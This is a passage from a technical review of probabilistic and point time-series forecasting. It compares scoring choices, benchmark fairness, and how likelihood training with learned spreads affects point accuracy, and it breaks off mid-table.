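Papers still differ in which number they take from the predicted distribution to compute MSE. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) uses the median, while *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) uses the mean, which is the right choice for MSE. The choice of score matters most for individual series. In *QuitoBench* (2026), which compares forecasters on 232,200 test cases, the same model came first overall on both MAE and MSE, but the model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in only 54% of individual cases.

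Quantile forecasts don't give the mean directly. Many foundation models output only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and averaging them leaves out the tails. For the lognormal flow, this average is 1.33, about halfway between the median and the true mean, and the MSE is still 2% above its minimum. So on skewed data, such a model should be at a slight disadvantage in MSE against a network trained on squared error, even if all nine quantiles are perfect.

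### Noise from averaging sampled paths

A generative forecaster produces sampled paths, and the user averages them to estimate the mean. If the model is correct, the outcome and each sampled value at a given step are independent draws from the same distribution, with some variance $v$. The average of $S$ samples varies around the true mean with variance $v/S$, and the outcome varies around it with variance $v$. The expected squared error is therefore

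$$v + \frac{v}{S} = v\left(1+\frac1S\right).$$

The MSE is 1% above its minimum with 100 paths, 5% above with 20, and 100% above with one. These percentages are the same at every horizon step, but the absolute increase grows with $h$ because $v$ does.

The effect on MAE is smaller. For normal distributions, the MAE rises by 0.5% with 100 paths, 2.5% with 20 and 41% with one. Users who need the median can take the median of the samples instead of their average. The sample median's variance is about 1.6 times that of the sample average for a normal distribution, but about a third of it for the lognormal flow, so the number of paths needed depends on the shape of the distribution. The CRPS, when computed directly from the samples, is inflated in expectation by the same factor as the MSE, $1+1/S$.

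None of this is a reason to train a point forecaster instead. The user can draw more paths, at the cost of more computation.

### Forecasts that look like real outcomes

The most accurate single-number forecast may not resemble any outcome that actually occurs. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows a forecast from the foundation model TimesFM 2.5 that misses every sharp spike in a series but still has a good mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 0.66. The MASE divides the forecast's absolute error by the average error of a simple forecast that repeats an earlier value, so a score below 1 is better than the simple forecast. If nobody can predict when the spikes will come, a smooth forecast may well give the lowest MASE.

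Green and colleagues examine this conflict. They call forecasts realistic if, over many dates, their distribution matches that of the actual outcomes at the same step. Their main measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average absolute difference between forecasts and outcomes after each set is sorted and the two are paired in order, smallest with smallest.

Their theorem uses the conditional uncertainty gap, the share of the variance at step $h$ that the past can't explain. If the gap is above zero, no deterministic forecast can both minimise the MSE and match the distribution of outcomes. "Deterministic" means that the same past always leads to the same number. The proof has two parts:

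1. The forecast with the lowest MSE is the conditional mean. Its variance across dates is only $1-\text{gap}$ times the variance of the outcomes, so the two distributions differ.
2. A forecast with the right distribution must vary more than the conditional mean does. It is therefore a different forecast, and since only the conditional mean minimises the MSE, its MSE is higher.

The constant-noise series from the first section, where each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, shows the size of the conflict. Actual values have a standard deviation of 1.67. The forecasts with the lowest MSE have a standard deviation of 1.33 at step 1 and only 0.18 at step 10, where they stay close to the long-run mean. Repeating today's value at every step gives forecasts with the same distribution as the actual values, and no deterministic forecast with that distribution has a lower MSE for this series.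 But the MSE of repeating today's value is still 11% above the minimum at step 1, 22% at step 2 and 81% at step 10.

Blending the lowest-MSE forecast with today's value adds much less error than using today's value alone. The Wasserstein distance falls in proportion to the weight on today's value, while the extra MSE grows with the square of that weight, so a small loss of accuracy can make forecasts much more realistic. A 5% rise in MSE removes 48% of the distance at step 2 and 25% at step 10.

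Green and colleagues first tested this on the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control, with added noise. They simulated 1,000 futures from each starting point to estimate the gap. In one setting, the gap rose from 5% at step 20 to 87% at step 200. They compared linear regression, small neural networks and decision trees, each in a direct and a recursive version. When the gap was small, the methods had similar accuracy and realism. When it was large, the methods lay along a curve, from accurate ones whose forecasts were too smooth to less accurate ones whose forecasts were realistic. In 84% of cases, moving from the most accurate method to the next one along the curve improved realism by a larger percentage than it increased MSE.

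They then used nine real datasets on energy, traffic, weather, air quality and finance. With seven variables from each dataset and 200 horizon steps, this gave 12,600 cases. In each case they looked for the most realistic method whose MSE was at most 5% above the lowest. The median reduction in Wasserstein distance was 17.3%.

The typical success rate, meaning the share of cases in which the gain in realism exceeded the loss in MSE, was only 30.6%. On one traffic dataset, the median gain was 27.7% but the success rate was 13.2%. Any gain above 5% counts as a success, so these numbers are compatible only if the median leaves out cases with no suitable alternative. The 17.3% is therefore a typical gain where an alternative existed, and in about 70% of cases no alternative improved realism by more than it worsened MSE.

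The result held when the candidates were stronger networks, including PatchTST and N-BEATS, with median gains between 9% and 17% on five datasets. It was weaker under other definitions of realism. With dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of whole paths, the median gain was 7% and the success rate was 10%.

The Wasserstein distance also doesn't account for which forecast belongs to which date, so adding pure noise can lower it. At step 10 of the constant-noise series, replacing the exact mean with the average of 20 sampled paths raises the MSE by 5% and cuts the distance by 16%. That reduction is close to the median gain on the real data, although the new forecasts contain no additional information about the future. Green and colleagues recognise that marginal realism doesn't establish calibration. They recommend treating MSE as the main constraint, using realism to choose among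 nearly tied models, and checking coverage and interval width.

Such a choice makes sense for someone who needs plausible inputs for a simulation or a stress test, but not every probabilistic forecaster has to make it. A model can report its mean as the point forecast and use its full distribution for everything else, so the conflict arises only when a single number has to do both jobs.

The experiments included normalizing flows, generative models that transform simple noise into forecasts. Flows that reported one sampled path never had the lowest MSE. Flows that reported their mean had the lowest MSE in about 20% of cases, compared with 60% for direct point forecasters. On the electricity data, they did slightly better than the point forecasters, with the lowest MSE in 42% of cases against 40%. Nobody tuned the models for each dataset, so these results don't establish which family is better,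 but they do show that reporting the mean instead of one sample can take the same model from never having the lowest MSE to having it regularly.

### Comparisons across different architectures

Researchers have often compared point and probabilistic forecasters by scoring well-known models of each kind on the same data. *ProbTS* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) is a useful large-scale example. It searched the same grid of training settings for every model, trained each one with five random seeds and drew 100 samples from each probabilistic model. It measured point accuracy with the normalised MAE (NMAE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute values. The table compares PatchTST, a point forecaster, with CSDI, a diffusion model.

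| Data and forecast length | PatchTST, NMAE | CSDI, NMAE | PatchTST, CRPS | CSDI, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 24 steps | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Weather, 192 steps | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Transformer ETTm1, 96 steps | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| Transformer ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.328 | 0.557 | 0.328 | 0.437 |

On ETTm1, CSDI was 13% better on CRPS and 13% worse on NMAE. On electricity use and weather, it was at least level on both measures, and on ETTh1 it was far behind on both. These results vary too much between datasets for learning uncertainty to reduce point accuracy by a fixed amount.

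The CRPS comparison also favours CSDI. PatchTST outputs only one number, so its CRPS equals its absolute error and its two columns are identical. If its errors on ETTm1 were normal, keeping the same point forecasts but adding the correct distribution to each would lower its CRPS by 29%, to about 0.19. With Laplace errors, it would be about 0.20. Both values are lower than CSDI's 0.236.

On point accuracy, however, the comparison gives PatchTST an advantage. Zhang and colleagues used CRPS to decide which version of each network to keep during training. This selected the PatchTST version with the lowest absolute error, but the CSDI version with the best distribution, which may not have had CSDI's best point forecasts. Sampling noise explains very little, since using 100 samples adds only about 1% to either score.

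The models also normalise past data differently. PatchTST rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, while the probabilistic models mostly used simpler scaling or none. With each model's usual normalisation, GRU NVP, a recurrent network with a normalizing flow, did worse than PatchTST on both measures on ETTh1. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models PatchTST's rescaling, GRU NVP outperformed PatchTST. At least part of GRU NVP's apparent disadvantage therefore came from a design choice unrelated to uncertainty.

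*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 100 tasks by MASE, for which the median is the best point forecast, and by a scaled pinball loss over nine quantiles. It reports how much each model reduces the error relative to a forecast that repeats the previous season. CatBoost, which combines decision trees, reduced the MASE by 23.7%, compared with 20.5% for TFT, a neural network. Choosing by MASE alone would therefore favor CatBoost, but TFT reduced the pinball loss by 32.2%, compared with 23.0% for CatBoost.

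The two scores conflict less at the top of the rankings. Chronos-2, which predicts quantiles, came first on both. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports later standings for the same tasks, in which the top five entries all come from model families that predict quantiles: TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. Khwaja and colleagues found that the largest Toto 2.0 model had the best average rank for both CRPS and MASE on Qiao and colleagues' benchmark of 98 tasks.

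So models trained to predict quantiles can still lead on point accuracy. We can't tell from these benchmarks whether quantile training helps or hurts, because they don't include a version of Chronos-2 or Toto 2.0 trained only to predict a single number. The leaders also differ from older point forecasters in size and training data, and either difference could hide a loss of accuracy of several percent from quantile training.

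### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of learning uncertainty, the two models should have the same backbone, training data, input window and normalisation, and differ only in the output head and training loss.

The point forecaster's training loss should match the score. For MSE, the natural comparison is between the probabilistic model's mean and a network trained on squared error; for MAE, it is between the model's median and a network trained on absolute error. If a study instead uses MAE to compare a quantile model with a network trained on squared error, any gain from the quantile model might come entirely from predicting the median rather than from modeling uncertainty. Studies that report both scores therefore need two point forecasters and should take both the mean and the median from the probabilistic model.

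A fair test gives both versions the same number of tuning attempts but lets their settings differ, because a learning rate that works for squared error may be too high or too low for a likelihood loss. The rule for stopping training also matters, as ProbTS shows. To compare point accuracy, the researcher should use the same point score on validation data to choose when to stop each version, and can also report the quality of the distribution at that stage.

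The number of random seeds needed depends on how much results vary between them. On ETTm1 with 192-step forecasts, CSDI's NMAE had a standard deviation of about 7% across seeds. Comparing two models that vary this much, with five seeds each, gives a standard error of 4.4% for the difference, so a true 2% increase in error would be too small to detect. PatchTST varied by only about 0.3%, so five seeds would give a standard error of about 0.2%. But repeating the training doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test data. Shchur and colleagues address this by resampling their tasks 1,000 times and comparing both models on the same tasks each time.

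Finally, studies should report results separately for each horizon step. Most studies average over all steps, as *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) does for CRPS, and even benchmarks that list several forecast lengths usually give one average per length. In the constant-noise example, if one model's squared error were 10% higher than another's at step 1 and 5% lower at step 3, the differences would cancel almost exactly in the three-step average, and the models would look equally accurate.

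## How learning the spread can make the point forecast worse

A network that learns a spread as well as a mean can predict the mean less accurately than the same network trained on squared error. This can happen even if the two versions share a backbone, training data and normalisation, because the training loss differs. Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), the spread the network predicts for a case determines how much that case counts when the network learns to predict the mean.

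### How the spread weights each error

Training follows the slope, or gradient, of the loss. For an outcome $y$ and a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, the predicted mean $\mu$ enters the NLL only through the term $(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the slope for the mean is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The slope of half the squared error with respect to the predicted mean is $\mu-y$. The NLL divides this error by the predicted variance. Suppose two forecasts are both 2 units too high, one with a predicted standard deviation of 1 and the other with 3. Half the squared error has a slope of 2 for both. The NLL has a slope of 2 for the first and 2/9 for the second, so the forecast with the larger spread gets one ninth of the weight.

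The slope for the variance is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

It averages zero when the variance equals the mean squared error of similar forecasts, which is the best variance given earlier. This holds whatever causes the errors, so a case gets a large spread if its outcomes are noisy or if the network has fitted its mean badly.

The lower weight can be useful when the spread reflects real noise, because noisy outcomes carry less information about the mean. Wang and colleagues present this weighting as an advantage of likelihood training (see the next section). It makes the point forecast worse when the network can't fit every case well, or doesn't yet.

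### A model too simple for its data

Suppose half of all dates are calm, with outcomes that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half are volatile, with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. A flexible network would learn both means. A simpler one can output only a single centre $c$, although it can output a separate spread for each kind of date. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(c) = \tfrac12\big(1+c^2\big) + \tfrac12\big(9+(1-c)^2\big),$$

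which is lowest at $c=0.5$, where it equals 5.25.

Under the NLL, the best variances for a given centre are the two brackets in this formula. The slope for the centre is then zero when

$$\frac{c}{1+c^2} = \frac{1-c}{9+(1-c)^2},$$

which gives $c\approx 0.09$. The MSE at that centre is 5.42, about 3% higher. More data or longer training wouldn't remove the difference, because 0.09 really is the centre with the lowest NLL.

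The MSE rises only on the volatile dates, from 9.25 to 9.82, and drops on the calm dates, from 1.25 to 1.01. The overall increase depends on how far apart the means are. If the volatile mean were 3 instead of 1, the overall MSE would rise by 24%.

Modern networks can output many different centres, but they still have to divide a limited capacity between cases and, in multi-step forecasting, between horizon steps. In the constant-noise example from the first section, the error variances at steps 1 to 3 are 1, 1.64 and 2.05, so the NLL gives an error at step 3 about half the weight of an error at step 1. An MSE averaged over the horizon weights them equally. A network trained on the NLL may therefore fit the early steps more closely and the later ones less closely, even though the later steps contribute most to the average MSE.

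### When a poor fit looks like noise

If the network is flexible enough to fit every mean, the NLL and the squared error have the same best solution, which is the true mean. But training may never reach it. Imagine a network that forecasts electricity demand and has already learned the night hours but not the morning peak. Its typical error is 0.1 at night and 3 at the peak, while the real noise is 0.1 at all hours. Training on the NLL can then go wrong as follows:

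1. The network raises its predicted spread at the peak to about 3, to match its errors there.
2. Each peak hour now has 1/900 of the weight of a night hour.
3. Training mostly refines the night hours, so their errors and spreads shrink further.
4. The relative weight of the peak falls again.

Once the spreads match the errors, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude $0.1/0.01 = 10$ for a typical night error and $3/9 = 1/3$ for a typical peak error. Under squared error (scaled by 1/2), the magnitudes would be 0.1 and 3.

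In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a sine curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. Networks trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but those trained on the NLL had still not fitted the whole curve after 10 million. The failure recurred across random seeds, optimisers and network designs.

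The noise was the same everywhere, so the correct spread was constant. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a spread to match. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. When part of the curve began to fit, that part gained weight in training and the rest lost it. A stretch that the network predicts only by its average has a typical error of 0.28, which is 28 times the noise, and gets about 1/800 of the weight of a stretch that fits perfectly.

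Predictions for rare cases can get worse in the same way. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) generated 498 noisy points in the middle of a range and placed one more far out on each side, exactly on the true curve. A network trained on squared error fitted both isolated points, but a network trained on the NLL missed one of them badly and predicted a larger spread there instead. The same could happen with a public holiday that appears only once or twice in the training data.

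### Evidence from outside forecasting

The most direct tests of this loss of accuracy come from ordinary regression, where the cases have no time order. Stirn and colleagues proposed a strict baseline for these tests. They take a network that outputs a mean and a spread, remove every part used only for the spread, and train the rest on squared error. Both networks can represent exactly the same means. Stirn and colleagues call a spread-learning model "faithful" if its mean is at least as accurate as the baseline's.

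They tested the methods on 11 standard datasets by ten-fold cross-validation, with the same folds and starting weights for each method. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) for six of the datasets, in units of the target's standard deviation, and the resulting ratio of MSEs.

| Dataset | Mean-only baseline, RMSE | NLL, RMSE | NLL's MSE relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine quality | 0.777 | 0.786 | 1.02 |
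| Power plant output | 0.220 | 0.227 | 1.06 |
| Concrete strength | 0.265 | 0.315 | 1.41 |
| Boston house prices | 0.304 | 0.374 | 1.51 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.025 | 0.533 | about 470 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.023 | 0.657 | about 850 |

Over all 11 datasets, the median increase in MSE was about 42%, and the NLL matched the baseline only on red wine quality. Seitzer and colleagues got similar results on 12 datasets of this type. Training on squared error gave the best RMSE, or one statistically tied with the best, on all 12, while training on the NLL did so on five.

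The very large ratios occurred only on targets that the baseline predicts almost perfectly, as with the sine curve. On such targets, a badly fitted region looks hundreds of times noisier than a well-fitted one. On the two wine datasets, where the baseline's errors are about three quarters as large as the target's variation, learning the spread increased the error by 2% or less. Many forecasting problems are closer to the wine data than to naval propulsion, though short-term forecasts of smooth series can also be very accurate.

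In the regression test closest to forecasting, networks predict how an object will move after a simulated agent acts. Seitzer and colleagues searched for the best settings for each loss and then trained five networks with them. In a simple sliding task, the RMSE was 0.0192 with the NLL and 0.0068 with squared error. In a robot-arm task, it was 0.00163 with the NLL and 0.00103 with squared error. In the sliding task, the NLL network fitted the easy cases very precisely but fitted a tail of difficult ones poorly. The difficult cases were the most important to predict because they captured the physical interactions.

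Later results cast doubt on how general the problem is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on molecular properties, ages estimated from photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. They stopped training each version when its mean was most accurate on held-out data, and the mean absolute errors were then similar. Compared with a network trained only for the mean, a network trained with the ordinary NLL had an error 4% to 7% higher on four molecular energies, 6% lower on house prices and almost equal on ages.

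Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers lost accuracy by stopping training when the validation NLL was lowest. A large network can fit its training data so closely that its errors there approach zero, and its predicted spreads then shrink towards zero. These overconfident spreads make the validation NLL worse while the mean is still improving, so training stops too early. This explanation is plausible for some results, but it can't account for the sine curve, where 10 million updates weren't enough. MAE may also understate the loss of accuracy, because it gives less weight to large errors and the NLL underweights the cases that tend to have them.

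### Evidence from time series

*Heads, Not Backbones* comes closest to a controlled test in forecasting. It compares a point head, a Gaussian head and a head that outputs a mixture of four normal distributions, each trained with the same four backbones. For each series, it reports the MSE relative to a simple benchmark, averaged over backbones and horizons. The table shows these figures as changes from the point head.

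| Series | Change in relative MSE, Gaussian head | Change, mixture head |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | +2.5% | +1.7% |
| Euro–dollar returns, daily | +4.6% | +1.5% |
| US Treasury yields, daily | +89% | −3% |
| VIX volatility index, daily | +284% | +3% |

The Gaussian head was less accurate on all five series. Its accuracy dropped sharply on Treasury yields and the VIX, but the mixture head had no comparable drop, so learning uncertainty doesn't by itself explain it. The VIX is usually low, with occasional extreme spikes, and a single normal distribution describes it poorly.

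On the monthly returns, the Gaussian head's MSE, averaged over the four backbones, was 0.6% lower than the point head's at a horizon of one month, but 0.5% higher at three months, 1.1% higher at six and 1.6% higher at twelve. Each test period used only one random seed, and there were no significant differences in monthly squared error among the 12 combinations of head and backbone. The point head used the Huber loss, which treats large errors like absolute errors, so the baseline isn't exactly a network trained on squared error.

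The study dropped a fifth backbone, PatchTST, from the main comparison because its density heads failed. With a Gaussian head, its MAE on daily S&P 500 returns was about three times that of the other backbones at a horizon of one day and eight times at five days. With a point head, PatchTST worked on every series. According to the study, the density heads probably failed because PatchTST produces badly scaled spreads. A minimum spread might fix this, but nobody tested it. Leaving PatchTST out makes the average loss of point accuracy from a Gaussian head look smaller.

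In the comparison of output heads mentioned earlier, Adler and colleagues froze the backbones of foundation models and trained only the heads. The median forecasts from the quantile, Student's t and mixture heads were about equally accurate, and those from the Gaussian head were occasionally slightly worse. This is reassuring, but freezing the backbones removes much of the risk that learning the spread will harm the point forecast. The backbones had already learned to represent difficult cases, mostly under a quantile loss, and the new loss couldn't change those representations.

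In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) trained the whole model with each of two losses. With the same data and architecture, replacing the NLL of a mixture distribution with the pinball loss reduced the MASE by 12%, from 0.85 to 0.744. The CRPS fell by only 5%, from 0.58 to 0.553, so training with the NLL had apparently harmed point accuracy more than the quality of the whole distribution. If the mixture's median came from 100 sampled values, as was usual for the previous version of Moirai, sampling noise would explain less than one percentage point of the difference.

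The pinball loss has an advantage on this measure because it trains the median directly. But both versions of the model learn uncertainty, so the 12% difference comes from the way one of them learns it. The slope of the pinball loss does not involve dividing an error by a predicted variance. *FinCast* (2025), a foundation model for financial series, also suggests that learning uncertainty does not generally make point forecasts worse. Replacing its combined point and quantile loss with plain squared error made its results 7.6% worse.

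None of these foundation-model tests compares the NLL directly with squared error, so it remains unknown how much point accuracy a large pretrained forecaster loses when trained with the NLL.

### Changing the weights

The simplest remedy weakens the link between spread and weight. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's NLL by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, and treat this factor as a fixed number when they compute the slope. Without that precaution, the network could lower the loss by changing the factor itself. The slope for the mean becomes

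$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} .$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary NLL. With $\beta=0.5$ a case has a weight of $1/\sigma$, and with $\beta=1$ the slope is the same as for squared error. For a given mean, the best spread stays the same. In the example with a single centre, the results are:

| Exponent $\beta$ | Weight at $\sigma=3$ compared with $\sigma=1$ | Centre | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
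| 0 | 1/9 | 0.09 | 5.42 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 5.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.25 |

An exponent of 0.5 reduces the extra MSE from 3% to about 1%. A point forecaster trained on mean absolute error (MAE) would also predict 0.25, since that is the median of the pooled outcomes. So part of the extra MSE that seems to come from learning uncertainty can also appear in a point forecaster trained on MAE.

Seitzer and colleagues recommend an exponent of 0.5 as a starting point. It fitted the sine curve well, and in the robot-arm task it lowered the RMSE from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly better than squared error. Raising the exponent to 1 gave an RMSE of 0.00102 and a worse log-likelihood, 21.3 compared with 24.7. The method needs almost no extra computation. *Halo* (2026) uses it for a Gaussian forecaster, and *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) adopted it after a head trained on squared error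 produced forecasts that were too flat.

A network trained with the weighted loss can still be less accurate than one that predicts only the mean. On the concrete data, the RMSE was 6.08 with the NLL, 5.61 with an exponent of 0.5 and 5.55 with an exponent of 1, but 4.96 with squared error. On the yacht data, the weighted loss did worse than the NLL with both exponents. The exponent is also one more setting to tune, and a value near 1 gives up most of the benefit of giving noisy cases less weight.

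### Shielding the mean

Restoring the mean's own slope isn't always enough, because the mean and the spread usually share a backbone. Improving the spread changes the shared features, which can make the mean worse. Stirn and colleagues therefore make two changes:

1. They multiply the mean's slope by the predicted variance, which turns it back into $\mu-y$.
2. They stop the spread's slope from changing the backbone, so that it trains only the spread's own head.

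The backbone and the mean head then receive the same updates as in the mean-only baseline. With the same random seed, both models predict the same mean at every step of training, so the method is faithful by construction.

Neither change was enough on its own on the naval data. The baseline's RMSE was 0.025, compared with 0.207 when only the mean's gradient was restored and 0.581 when only the backbone was protected. The weighted loss with an exponent of 1 also restores the mean's gradient without protecting the backbone, yet its RMSE was 0.026. This is probably because it also multiplies the spread's gradient by the predicted variance, which keeps that gradient from becoming huge where the variance is tiny.

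A shielded mean is identical to the baseline's, so it can never be more accurate. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge this. On one of their datasets on suppressing gene expression, training with the weighted loss and an exponent of 0.5 gave an MSE 5% below the baseline's.

Shielding can also make the spread worse. A backbone trained only to predict the mean may discard information that matters only for the spread. For example, gusty weather might leave the expected output of a wind farm unchanged but make it much less certain. Jordahn and colleagues found signs of this problem on several molecular energies, where the shielded method's changing spread scored worse on likelihood than a constant spread.

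### Fitting the mean first

A forecaster can also train the mean on squared error, freeze it, and then fit the spread to the mean's errors. *ProbRes* (2026) does this by training a second model to predict the logarithm of each squared error, so any method for forecasting a mean can also forecast volatility. For normal errors, the average logarithm of the squared error is 1.27 below the logarithm of the variance, so exponentiating it gives only 28% of the true variance. Multiplying by a constant removes this bias if the standardised errors have the same distribution at every date.

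Like shielding, staged training prevents learning the spread from either harming or improving the mean. The user also has to decide when the mean has finished training. If they stop too soon, the spread model learns the mean's remaining mistakes as if they were noise. Separate networks for the mean and the spread have to learn many of the same patterns twice. If the mean network has nearly memorised its training data, the errors left for the second stage are too small, so the spread will be too narrow.

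Freezing the forecaster and estimating the spread from held-out errors avoids that last problem, as do the local corrections described earlier. Jordahn and colleagues attach small linear heads to several layers of a trained network, because the earlier layers may retain information about the spread that the last one has lost. They fit each head to held-out data and average the resulting distributions. On most of their datasets, the likelihood was at least as good as that of networks trained for both the mean and the spread. For one molecular energy, the method needed only 200 held-out cases to beat those networks. The mean doesn't change, so any weakness that joint training might have corrected remains.

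## When learning the spread makes the point forecast better

Giving noisy cases less weight can also improve the point forecast when the network can fit every case but has limited data.

### Weighting by the inverse of the variance

Suppose someone estimates a single mean from 200 observations, 100 with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the plain average is

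$$\frac{100\times 1 + 100\times 9}{200^2} = 0.025 .$$

If each observation instead has a weight of one over its variance, a noisy observation counts one ninth as much as a quiet one, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{100/1 + 100/9} = 0.009 .$$

The 100 quiet observations alone would give 0.010, so adding the noisy ones makes the estimate worse if they get equal weight and slightly better if they are weighted correctly.

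The Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) applies these weights automatically once the network's predicted spreads are right. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for a series with a constant mean and two noise levels. The ratio of the plain average's variance to the weighted average's variance is the mean noise variance times the mean of one over the noise variance. This ratio is 2.8 in the example, but only 1.17 if the noisy observations have a standard deviation of 1.5. The proof assumes that the noise variances are known or consistently estimated, and they offer it as a reason to use the NLL, not as a proof about their whole network.

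The weights don't have to be exact. The beta-weighted loss with an exponent of 0.5, described in the previous section, weights each case by one over its standard deviation. This lowers the variance to 0.011, which achieves 86% of the possible reduction.

A better estimate of the mean may hardly change the MSE, because most of the error is noise in the outcomes. The average noise variance here is 5, so the expected MSE falls only from 5.025 to 5.009, or 0.3%. The gain is larger for models with many parameters. In a linear regression with 20 coefficients, the estimation error is roughly 20 times as large if the predictors are unrelated to the noise, and the MSE would fall from about 5.50 to 5.18, or 6%. Inverse-variance weighting should therefore help most when a model is prone to overfitting.

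Wang and colleagues also argue that a learned spread protects the mean from outliers. If the spread rises to match an error of size $r$, the loss becomes $\log r + \tfrac12$, which grows much more slowly than $r^2$. But the network predicts the spread from the recent past, so the spread can match only foreseeable errors. The network could also memorise outliers in its training data, but that wouldn't help with new ones. If a shock follows a calm window and the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, it gets four times the weight of an equal error where the predicted standard deviation is 1. The weighting therefore protects the mean from volatility that the network can predict, but makes it more sensitive to unexpected shocks.

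### Halo on electricity prices

The most direct evidence of a gain comes from *Halo*, which appeared in September 2026. Adam Cataldo took three existing point forecasters, added an output for the spread and trained them on a likelihood. The three were TimeXer, a transformer; GCGNet, which combines a graph network with a variational autoencoder; and CrossLinear, which has a single convolutional layer. He used a Gaussian loss for TimeXer and CrossLinear because they were designed for training on MSE, and a Laplace loss for GCGNet because it was designed for MAE. The data are hourly prices from five electricity markets and related series such as forecasts of demand and wind power.

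The table shows how the test errors changed relative to the original point forecasters.

| Market | TimeXer | GCGNet | CrossLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, MSE | −6.0% | −8.2% | −6.8% |
| PJM (eastern US), MSE | −1.9% | −6.2% | −16.9% |
| Belgium, MSE | −7.7% | −6.1% | −2.1% |
| France, MSE | −5.0% | −16.2% | −2.7% |
| Germany, MSE | +5.8% | −28.7% | −1.4% |
| Average MSE | −2.6% | −16.5% | −3.7% |
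| Average MAE | −1.7% | −11.0% | −3.9% |

Halo improved 28 of the 30 MSE and MAE results. The two exceptions were TimeXer's MSE and MAE for Germany, which both rose, the MAE by 0.9%.

Halo's settings are a more likely cause of its higher MSE on the German market than the market's price patterns. With the settings that TimeXer's designers had chosen for the point forecaster, Halo's German MSE was 0.3% below the original point forecaster's instead of 5.8% above it, though its MAE was still 0.5% higher. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) describes the German market as having few price spikes but the most frequent zero and negative prices of the five markets. This might make its spread harder to learn, but GCGNet had its largest gain there.

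Those runs also show that Halo's gains on TimeXer didn't come from extra tuning. Cataldo searched for new settings for each Halo model on validation data but reused the published settings for the point forecasters. Without that search, Halo still lowered TimeXer's average MSE by 3.0%, slightly more than with it, and improved nine of ten results. There is no such check for GCGNet or CrossLinear, whose gains were larger.

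Another test compared two ways to add the spread. One uses a second output head on the same network, and the other uses a separate network, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. For TimeXer, the average MSE fell by 2.6% with two heads and 3.8% with two networks. For CrossLinear, it fell by 3.4% and 3.7%. Cataldo concludes that the choice matters little. A separate spread network can't improve the features that the mean network uses, so it affects the mean mainly through the weight of each error. The gain with two networks is therefore what one would expect if it comes from inverse-variance weighting.

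The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Cataldo reports only one training run per result, with no measure of variation between seeds. Retuning alone changed TimeXer's MSE by 4% in Belgium and 6% in Germany, about as much as many of the gains. Still, if Halo had no effect and each of the 15 combinations of model and market were equally likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more would improve only about once in 2,000 trials. Random seeds are therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but an unfair advantage shared by all the Halo models could.

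GCGNet's 16.5% reduction is the least reliable. More than half of it comes from Germany, where the original GCGNet had an MSE 27% higher than TimeXer's. Without Germany, the reduction is 10%. GCGNet normally sees future values of the related series, but Cataldo withheld them to avoid leaking information. If GCGNet's published settings were chosen with those values available, the original model was at a disadvantage, and retuning could have removed it.

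Halo's Gaussian models used the beta-weighted loss with an exponent of 0.5 instead of the ordinary Gaussian NLL. Both this loss and the Laplace loss divide by the predicted scale only once. Halo is therefore evidence that mild weighting can help when forecasting day-ahead prices in one industry.

### VolDy-VAE and its baselines

Wang and colleagues report gains on a wider range of data. Their model, VolDy-VAE, is an autoencoder with a recurrent spread head. At the longest horizon, its normalised MAE (NMAE), averaged over six training runs, was the lowest of 13 models on all nine benchmarks. They conclude that it beats specialised point forecasters even on point accuracy.

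But Wang and colleagues gave the point forecasters in that comparison (PatchTST, iTransformer, FITS and Koopa) Gaussian heads and trained them on the NLL, so they were no longer point forecasters. Their scores match, to the third decimal, those in *$K^2$VAE* (2025), which also used Gaussian heads. The strongest competitor, the K²VAE model, isn't an MSE-trained baseline either, because its decoder predicts a mean and a spread and trains on a likelihood. The main table therefore compares ways of learning uncertainty, and doesn't show whether learning it improves point accuracy.

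Zhang and colleagues ran PatchTST with a single output on the same nine datasets, with the same input lengths, which allows a rough comparison with a real point forecaster. The table shows NMAE at the longest horizon (60 steps for influenza and 720 for the rest).

| Dataset | PatchTST, single output | PatchTST, Gaussian head | VolDy-VAE |
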